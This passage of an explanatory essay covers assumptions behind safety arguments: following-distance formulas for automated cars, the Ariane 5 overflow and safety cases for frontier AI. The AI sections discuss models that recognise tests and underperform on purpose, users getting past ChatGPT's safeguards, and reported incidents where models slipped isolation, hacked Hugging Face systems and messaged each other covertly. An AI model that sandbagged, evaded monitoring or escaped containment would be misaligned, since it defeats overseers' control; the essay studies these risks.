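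They first found a case outside the original proof, which assumes that the rear car has the weaker brakes. The formula compares only where the two cars stop. If the rear car brakes much harder, it can hit the front car while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is further back. For a rear car that brakes at 1 g (9.8 m/s²) and a front car that brakes at 0.3 g, the original formula gives a gap of zero at 25 m/s. Their corrected version gives 1.4 m.

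Most of their criticism concerns the inputs. Braking depends on the grip between tyres and road, and on a downhill slope gravity works against the brakes. Tyres that allow braking at 6 m/s² on the flat allow only about 5 m/s² on a 10% descent. The front car loses braking power too, but the gap in the example still grows from 39 to 47 m. Bends also use up grip. At 30 m/s, a bend with a radius of 300 m requires 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which leaves 5.2 of the original 6 m/s² for braking.

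The rear car's brakes may also be hot, wet or worn, and its tyres cold. The front car may have better brakes or tyres than those its manufacturer fitted, so Koopman and colleagues doubt that every car on public roads brakes at less than 1 g. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice. If the front car hits a fallen boulder, it stops faster than any brakes would allow.

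They calculated the required gap for different ranges of braking, with both cars at 25 m/s. The table gives some of their results.

| Braking of the rear car | Gap if the front car brakes at 0.7–1.0 g | Gap if the front car can exceed 1 g |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 g | 16.7 m | 48.6 m |
| 0.6–1.0 g | 40.5 m | 72.4 m |
| 0.3–0.4 g | 100.1 m | 131.9 m |
| 0.05–0.1 g (ice) | 695.3 m | 727.2 m |

The last column shows the formula's results for a front car that stops instantly. Dropping the limit on the front car's braking therefore adds about 32 m in every row. Uncertainty about the rear car's grip adds far more, because that car's stopping distance grows without limit as its grip approaches zero.

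Koopman and colleagues reject picking a "worst" value that only probably holds, which they say "simply buries the problem". They propose dividing the conditions in which a car may drive into many small regions, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, each with its own strict bounds. Engineers can then prove safety within each region, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right one. This avoids 700 m gaps on a dry summer road. But a car that misclassifies ice as wet asphalt will calculate its gap from the wrong bounds, so the proposal depends on how well the car can identify road conditions before it needs to brake. They also propose that the car test its brakes occasionally and switch to a more cautious region before a bridge in near-freezing weather.

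### Reasonable limits as a social choice

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that nobody can drive if they must allow for the absolute worst case. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot protect itself if the cars around it all steer into it, and a rule against ever being in that position would prevent it from driving at all. They base their standard on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Because social norms determine what is reasonable, they want regulators to set the assumed limits.

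The argument is strong for surrounding traffic and for sudden ice, where no finite gap is enough. It is weaker for the braking of the car in front. With no assumed limit on that braking, the gap in the 30 m/s example would be 95 m. If cars are 5 m long, a lane could carry about 1,100 cars an hour at that speed, compared with about 2,450 at a gap of 39 m. That is a large loss of capacity, but a society could choose to accept part of it.

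A regulator's limit can settle who is to blame for a crash without preventing it. If the regulator chooses 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 10, the car behind may still crash even though it has followed the rules. Whether 8 is a good choice depends partly on how often drivers brake harder than that.

Engineers can study that frequency without testing the automated car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that demonstrating a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours by driving alone would take about 30 billion miles, and that engineers would have to repeat the driving after every software change. Recordings of how other people brake stay useful after such a change, unless the new software makes other drivers behave differently, which would be another shift caused by the controller.

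### What the standard asks for

In 2022 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions that automated cars make about other road users. For each of several situations, it lists the assumptions that developers must at least consider. When a car follows another, for example, they must consider a maximum for the front car's braking. IEEE's slides on the standard (IEEE, 2022) give this maximum as a symbol, without a number. The maximum should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, defined as behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence.

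The slides give two regulatory precedents. A German rule lets developers assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², which corresponds to the 50 m gap in the example. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking by the automated car above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

The standard makes developers consider an assumption they might otherwise leave implicit. However, its minimum list covers the motion of other road users, but not the automated car's own brakes and grip, which matter most in the table above. IEEE's working group on the behavioural safety of automated driving also places perception and prediction errors outside the standard's scope, and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. IEEE's companion document, *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*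 (2024), gives guidance on choosing and validating the numbers.

### How hard drivers brake

Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, applied the standard's method to drone recordings of traffic on a university campus in Aachen. They set the limit for a front vehicle's braking at 2.01 m/s², the largest value in 328 cases from almost three hours of recording.

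This limit is the largest value seen in three quiet hours, which is a poor guide to an emergency stop, and it is far below what a car can do. At the campus speed limit of 50 km/h, with the rear car's other values as before, the RSS formula would give a gap of zero, and the corrected version about 1 m. With a limit of 8 m/s², the gap would be nearly 14 m.

The closest estimate of an exceedance rate comes from de Gelder and Op den Camp's *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023). They suggest that regulators choose how rare an event must be before developers may ignore it, then derive the limit from traffic data. Their data came from 20 drivers who repeatedly drove a 50 km route in a car with radar and a camera. In 63 hours, the vehicle in front braked 1,300 times.

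Kernel density estimation gave 5.41 m/s² for the average deceleration that front vehicles exceed once per 100 hours, while extreme-value fitting gave 3.36 m/s². For the deceleration exceeded once per 10 hours, the two estimates were closer, at 3.01 and 2.34 m/s². The data cover less than 100 hours, so the once-per-100-hours estimate depends heavily on how each method extrapolates beyond the observations.

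These are averages over a whole braking manoeuvre, whereas the RSS limit applies at every moment. De Gelder and Op den Camp assume that speed follows a sine curve during braking, so the peak deceleration is π/2 times the average. On that assumption, front vehicles would exceed 8 m/s² about once per 100 hours by the first method, but only about once per 2,800 hours by an extension of the second method's curve. Most of these peaks would do no harm, because a front car's stopping distance depends on its average deceleration, which a short peak barely changes.

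Cars that change lanes can violate the assumptions without braking. De Gelder and Op den Camp counted almost five cut-ins an hour, and *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) found in live traffic that both human drivers and driver-assistance systems changed lanes at distances shorter than a United Nations regulation requires. Under RSS, a car that cuts in recklessly is at fault, but the car behind still has too small a gap.

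Tests of automated cars may not reach the limit either. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the open-source driving system Autoware followed a braking car in 120 runs without a collision and always stopped at least 7.42 m behind it. The front car braked at 0.3 to 7.0 m/s², so the runs did not test braking at 8 or 10 m/s².

### A limit that held for Ariane 4

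On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a number too large for the software to store.

The rocket measured its orientation and motion with two identical units, one active and one on standby. The software in each unit converted a quantity related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, called horizontal bias, into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. About 37 seconds into the sequence, the value passed this limit in the standby unit, which shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces broke the rocket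 apart.

The project had taken the units and their software almost unchanged from Ariane 4. On that rocket's trajectory, horizontal bias could not reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

The calculation served to align the unit before lift-off and had no use in flight. On Ariane 4 it continued for a while after lift-off so that the launch team could restart quickly if a countdown stopped in its last seconds, which happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and did not need this feature. The board presumes that the project kept it because people were reluctant to change software that worked. The calculation would have ended by itself about ten seconds after the failure.

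### Who knew about the limit

While designing the software, engineers had examined every operation that could fail in this way and found seven variables at risk. They protected four but left three unprotected, including horizontal bias, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. It also found that the engineers who made the decision had not fully understood what values horizontal bias could take after lift-off. The limit was correct for Ariane 4, but that rocket's successful flights could not test whether the limit would hold on a different trajectory.

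Project partners at several contractual levels had agreed to the decision, but the source code did not refer directly to their reasons. The board writes that the volume of documentation had "essentially obscured, though not deliberately," the assumption from outside reviewers. The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so the supplier had no stated requirement to compare with the limit.

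### Why the tests missed it

The supplier tested the units rigorously, in some respects under harsher conditions than Ariane 5 would produce. But it did not test them on the Ariane 5 trajectory, because the specification did not include that trajectory. According to the board, a ground test with simulated acceleration signals and a turntable would have exposed the fault.

Engineers had a second chance to catch the error when they simulated complete flights. They had planned to include the real units but decided in 1992 to use software models instead. They argued that the units would already have passed their own tests, that artificial signals would not be precise enough and that only a model could simulate certain failures. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier tests or use on Ariane 4 had validated the units. Neither the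 equipment tests nor the flight simulations ran the real units on the Ariane 5 trajectory, which only the simulations used.

The standby unit did not help because it ran the same software. The board found that the Ariane programme had prepared mainly for random hardware failures, which a second unit can sensibly guard against. For the same reason, the specification required a unit to shut down after any software error. Exceeding the limit was fatal because of this shutdown, since the rocket no longer needed the horizontal bias value and could have kept flying with a wrong one.

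The accident shows that engineers can reuse a limit that was sound in one setting in another without carrying over its justification, and that expert reviews and extensive tests can miss the problem. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the board investigated this limit only after a rocket exploded, and nobody has a reason to investigate a reused limit that happens to hold. The investigators also had unusually good evidence. Searchers recovered both units from the wreckage, investigators read their memories, and simulations with the real trajectory reproduced the failure. After an accident with poorer records, engineers might never learn that something had exceeded a limit.

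The board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about its input values, include trajectory data in specifications and give justification documents the same attention as code. It also wanted every mission-critical device to have a statement of its operating limits, which would have let engineers spot the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory before the launch. Engineers could do the equivalent for a barrier filter by recording r together with the speeds, loads and surfaces for which someone had justified it.

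## Unverifiable assumptions in AI safety cases

The Ariane 5 board wanted engineers to write down their hidden assumptions where reviewers could find them. A safety case does this for a whole system. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries with dangerous equipment followed. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been trying to write them for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models.

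A safety case for the robot at the wall would be short. Its main claim is that the robot never hits the wall, and its argument is the robust barrier theorem. The evidence is a check of the filter's code and a log of the wind, and the main assumption is that the wind never pushes the robot faster than 0.2 m/s. For an AI model, the claim might be that releasing it creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Most of the evidence would come from tests, and no theorem connects the test results to the claim.

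### Who uses safety cases

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed using safety cases in both companies' own rules and government regulation. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic the same year, and its researchers have since written templates for particular arguments. Feakins and colleagues write that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

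In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" but concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described four kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended (alignment), isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before employees can use it and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment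 alone to prevent harm. After release, it can no longer isolate the model, so it relies more on alignment and blocking. The assumptions that matter most therefore change between stages.

Laws also require some of this work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses severe risks under Californian and European rules, including some risks from models that only its own staff use. Outsiders have also begun to check the company's safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

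### An argument from inability

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out one argument in detail. It is an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe to release because it could not do serious harm even without safeguards. Developers largely relied on such arguments at the time. The template has five steps:

1. Divide cyberattacks into familiar kinds and new kinds.
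2. For the familiar kinds, choose specific scenarios, starting with those that need the least skill. In one, the model helps a technical person without security expertise to break into critical infrastructure.
3. Choose test tasks that stand in for each scenario, such as exercises in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a computer system.
4. Test the model, and show that it does not raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
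5. Show that the tests brought out the model's full ability.

Tests cannot cover attacks that nobody has thought of, so for these the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline.

The table lists the main assumptions behind the argument.

| Assumption | Support in the template | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A model that cannot help with the easiest attacks is not dangerous in harder ones | Expert advice, outside review | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
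| Poor results on the test tasks mean little help in real attacks | Experiments, expert estimates | Evaluators may pick tasks the model does badly |
| The score thresholds match real attackers' skills | Tests on people of different skill levels | Volunteers lack real attackers' motives |
| The test setups cover the ways attackers would use the model | Expert advice | An attacker may build a more capable agent around the model |
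| Evaluators tried hard enough to bring out the model's ability | Extra training, records of the search, independent review | Attackers may have better data or secret techniques |
| The model did not underperform on purpose | Extra training, trends across models | Extra training may not bring out a hidden ability |
| The developer would notice new kinds of attack and respond in time | Monitoring, emergency plan | Harm may come too fast, and withdrawing a model costs money |
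| Nothing else about the test tasks matters | None | Evaluators may overlook something |
| Nothing else makes test scores too low | None | Evaluators may overlook something |

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that they give no evidence for the last two. They also assume that every attack is either familiar or new, which is true by definition.

This argument no longer applies to the strongest models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the company's model Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The developer of such a model has to argue from the model's safeguards and behaviour instead. Capability test results still determine which safeguards the model needs.

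### Test scores as lower limits

An inability argument needs an upper limit on a model's ability, but the best score that evaluators find is only a lower limit. A model that solves 25 of 40 test tasks might solve 35 with a better prompt, more tools or some extra training. Similarly, the steepest slope between samples is only a lower limit on a Lipschitz constant.

Developers know about this problem. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies' policies share an intention to run tests that do not underestimate a model's full capabilities. Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators keep improving the prompts, tools and training until the gains tail off. This rule is sensible, but evaluators who follow it can stop too early. On the bumpy line, where doubling the number of samples revealed nothing new, an engineer following the rule would have stopped with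 a slope estimate that was far too low.

They also recommend conservative thresholds. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 30 solved tasks, the developer could add safeguards at 20. This works if better methods would raise the score by no more than ten tasks, but evaluators do not know how large the increase would be. Similarly, an engineer who multiplies the steepest observed slope by a safety factor does not know how much steeper the true slope could be.

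A further assumption is that capability does not jump suddenly from one model to the next. Goemans and colleagues argue that a model could hide its ability during extra training only if there were a sudden, large jump in capability over its predecessors. They propose watching for such jumps by tracking how performance grows with model size and training computation. A smooth trend is useful evidence, but it comes from earlier models, and OpenAI's remark that each level of capability brings new complexity is a reason to doubt that the trend will always continue.

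### Tests that differ from use

Conditions change once a model leaves the test environment. When OpenAI's employees start using a model for real work, it gains access to the internet and to the company's internal messages and source code, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk. Public release then exposes the model to many more tasks and users, including some who want it to do harm.

The developer releases the model partly because it did well in tests, so a good test result helps create conditions the tests did not cover. This resembles the circularity in calibrating a safety filter, although here other people cause most of the change. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives a similar example from road traffic, where a million safe miles may no longer be representative if human drivers become more aggressive around automated cars.

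OpenAI tries to make its tests realistic by replaying records of employees' work with its programming assistant, Codex. Before releasing a model, it also reviews the alerts its monitors raised during internal use. Both checks should reveal problems that occur in programming and office work, but they provide little information about what a new group of users will try.

AI models add a difficulty that wind does not, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks but never in a task that it recognises as a test. If it recognised no tests, 299 random tests would expose the misbehaviour with 95% probability. If it recognises 90% of tests, each test has only a 0.1% chance of exposing the misbehaviour, and 299 tests expose it with 26% probability. Evaluators would then need about 3,000 tests to get back to 95%, and no number would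 be enough if the model recognised every test.

Goemans and colleagues considered deliberate underperformance hypothetical and very unlikely in the models of 2024. Dalrymple and colleagues warned in the same year that it would be hard to use testing to rule out a system that detects features unique to the test environment. OpenAI now also evaluates how easy a model is to monitor, for instance whether it writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat. That helps if the model keeps writing down such intentions after release.

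### Attackers' effort as a disturbance bound

A robust barrier filter protects against every disturbance up to size r. Similarly, a safety case against misuse covers every attacker up to some level of skill, money and persistence. Goemans and colleagues make this limit explicit. They say evaluators can use a limited search for hidden abilities if the scenario involves unskilled attackers, but need the best available methods if it involves sophisticated ones. Even those methods may find less than a government with a private database of security flaws could.

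Choosing a small limit makes the safety case easier to complete, just as a small r makes the robust condition easier to satisfy. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could similarly lead evaluators to choose tasks the model performs badly on.

The number of attackers matters as well as their skill. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards. A test team that makes 10,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of succeeding, but a million attempts by the public would produce about ten successes. Something like this happened with ChatGPT. Dalrymple and colleagues note that evaluators examined it for several months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

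The limit also goes out of date, because an attacker can achieve more with the same effort when somebody publishes a better tool for building AI agents. Goemans and colleagues therefore want developers to follow public benchmarks and programming forums for such improvements, but they acknowledge that some people have reasons to keep their improvements secret.

### How much a false assumption adds to the risk

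Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for the possibility that a safety argument is wrong. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that some assumption is false, in which case failure is 10% likely. The total is

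0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005,

or 0.5%, about 5,000 times the reported figure. A more careful calculation that reduced one in a million to one in a billion would leave the total at 0.5%. Halving the chance of a false assumption would halve the total.

The 5% and 10% are only illustrations, and anyone who uses the formula has to guess such numbers. Ord and colleagues reply that crude guesses are enough to show when a very small probability is not credible. They estimate from retractions that at least one scientific paper in 1,000 has a serious flaw. If the chance of a flaw were only one in 1,000, and a flaw still made failure 10% likely, the total risk would be about 100 times the reported one in a million. The correction matters much less for larger risks. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the total would still be 10%.

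They also distinguish three ways an argument can fail: an inadequate theory, an inadequate model of the particular case, or a mistake in the calculations. For a barrier filter, the theory is the robust theorem and the model includes r. If an engineer is 99.9% sure of the theorem and of the code but only 95% sure of r, the chance that all three are right is 94.8%, and checking the proof again can hardly raise it.

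A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each argument has a 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is only 0.25%. If failure is 10% likely when every argument is unsound and negligible otherwise, adding the second argument reduces the total risk from 0.5% to 0.025%. But two arguments that rely on the same test results could fail together, as the two identical units on Ariane 5 did.

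### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone will never justify enough confidence in powerful AI systems. They propose "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or at least that its probability of failure is below some bound.

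A robust barrier filter is a small example of the same design. Its world model is f̂ and the bound r, its specification is h ≥ 0, and the barrier theorem provides the proof. The proposal extends this approach to systems that write software, diagnose diseases or screen orders for synthetic DNA, where the world model must cover far more than the motion of one machine.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. The set plays the same role as the box of possible disturbances in a robust filter, and the proof holds only if people stay within it. If the set is too large, the system may be unable to do anything useful. For example, a car may be unable to drive in traffic if it must allow for every driver around it steering into its lane.

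In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that with a world model you have not "actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality well enough, and he would rather spend the time on specific threats. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson notes that today's drones come without proofs that they cannot crash. He argues that such proofs would be so valuable that examples would already exist if they were practical. Researchers have proved that drones with barrier filters avoid collisions, but only for winds up to an assumed limit, which supports his doubt that such proofs are practical in the real world.

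Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave three replies:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that it proves safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.
- An AI system that is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world well. It should therefore be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models.
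- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

The formula in the first reply is useful only with evidence for ε. Over 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.1% guarantees only a 37% chance of safety, while an ε of one in a million guarantees 99.9%. Estimating such a small ε from data runs into the same problems as estimating a rare exceedance. The second reply makes it plausible that an accurate model can exist, but not that people could check it. A safety proof also has to cover everything the system might do, while a dangerous system only has to predict the consequences of its own plan.

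The third reply is the most convincing. Testing also rests on assumptions, and reviewers can more easily dispute a written assumption. The reply does not fully answer Hatfield-Dodds, though, because a developer with limited time still has to choose between building a world model and studying specific threats.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want to monitor the system for signs that the world model is wrong, and to switch to a simpler, trustworthy backup if it is. A critic who commented on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the proposal, calls monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". Monitoring is useful when the guarantee is conditional, because it can reveal that the condition has failed. But as the comment illustrates, "guaranteed" is easy to read as unconditional.

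### Doubts, confidence and monitoring

Researchers who work on safety cases have several ways to handle assumptions they cannot prove. One is to list **defeaters**, specific reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence, such as the possibility that attackers have better training data. Reviewers can use written defeaters to see where to look, guidance that the reviewers of Ariane 5 lacked. But a list can contain only the doubts that somebody has thought of, and Goemans and colleagues call this uncertainty about completeness perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

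Developers can also assign a probability to each claim, as Goemans and colleagues suggest, instead of treating it as true or false, as the template does. If a developer is 95% sure of each of the nine assumptions in the table and they are independent, the chance that all nine are true is only 63%. At 99% each, it is 91%. If a single oversight would make all nine false together, 95% confidence in each means a 95% chance that all are true, so the developer also needs to know how the assumptions depend on one another.

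Assigning a probability to each claim does not make the argument sound, and the safety case format may itself encourage bias. Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Safety engineers similarly worry about "paper safety", where a document merely confirms a decision already made.

Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should begin with the design and continue until the system goes out of service. They write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because test planes do not crash. An AI developer could, for example, change a model's training to limit its knowledge of weapons, and record the reasons for the change. Confidence in the model's safety would then not depend only on failed attempts to make the finished model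 misbehave.

Monitoring assumptions during operation can catch some of the remaining mistakes. 日本時事新聞 describes two failures of isolation at OpenAI that show its value. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did so through an internal service for downloading software. Agents that were supposed to be separate also used this service to leave one another messages. OpenAI began its security response on 5 July, a day after the service became unstable and stopped.

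OpenAI then tightened its isolation and monitoring. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The assumption of isolation was false again, but a monitor detected the breach within 15 minutes. A person began to investigate three minutes later, and the job stopped after 2.5 hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which matters because, as with the robot in the wind, an alarm is useful only if the response comes before the harm.

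### Assumptions without units

The comparison with barrier functions fails because AI safety cases depend on quantities that developers have no agreed way to measure. A disturbance has units, and an engineer can estimate it while the robot is running and compare it with r. There is no such unit for an attacker's effort, a model's alignment or the quality of a search for hidden abilities. A test score of 25 tasks solved out of 40 does not translate into a known amount of help for an attacker. Goemans and colleagues define acceptable risk in words because a number would make the definition look more rigorous than current methods can support.

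Engineers find the RKHS norm almost impossible to estimate, but it has an exact definition, so anyone who knows the function and the kernel will calculate the same value. In an AI safety case, however, evaluators with the same test results can reasonably disagree about whether the search for hidden abilities was thorough enough.

Without units, nobody can calculate how much a small mistake matters. With strong enough motors, the robot's overshoot grows only in proportion to the excess wind, but developers have no comparable formula for how much the risk grows if attackers are slightly more persistent than expected. The risk might rise slightly, or one extra attempt might bypass the safeguards entirely. The 10% chance of failure under a false assumption in Ord and colleagues' calculation therefore has to remain a guess.

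Assumptions about an AI system's isolation are much easier to measure than assumptions about what a model would do in situations that nobody has tested, which makes them closer to a bound on the wind. A monitor can record whether a model has connected to the internet, how long the connection lasted and where the data went. Engineers can also test the barriers that isolate the model by attacking them, and OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to do this continually.
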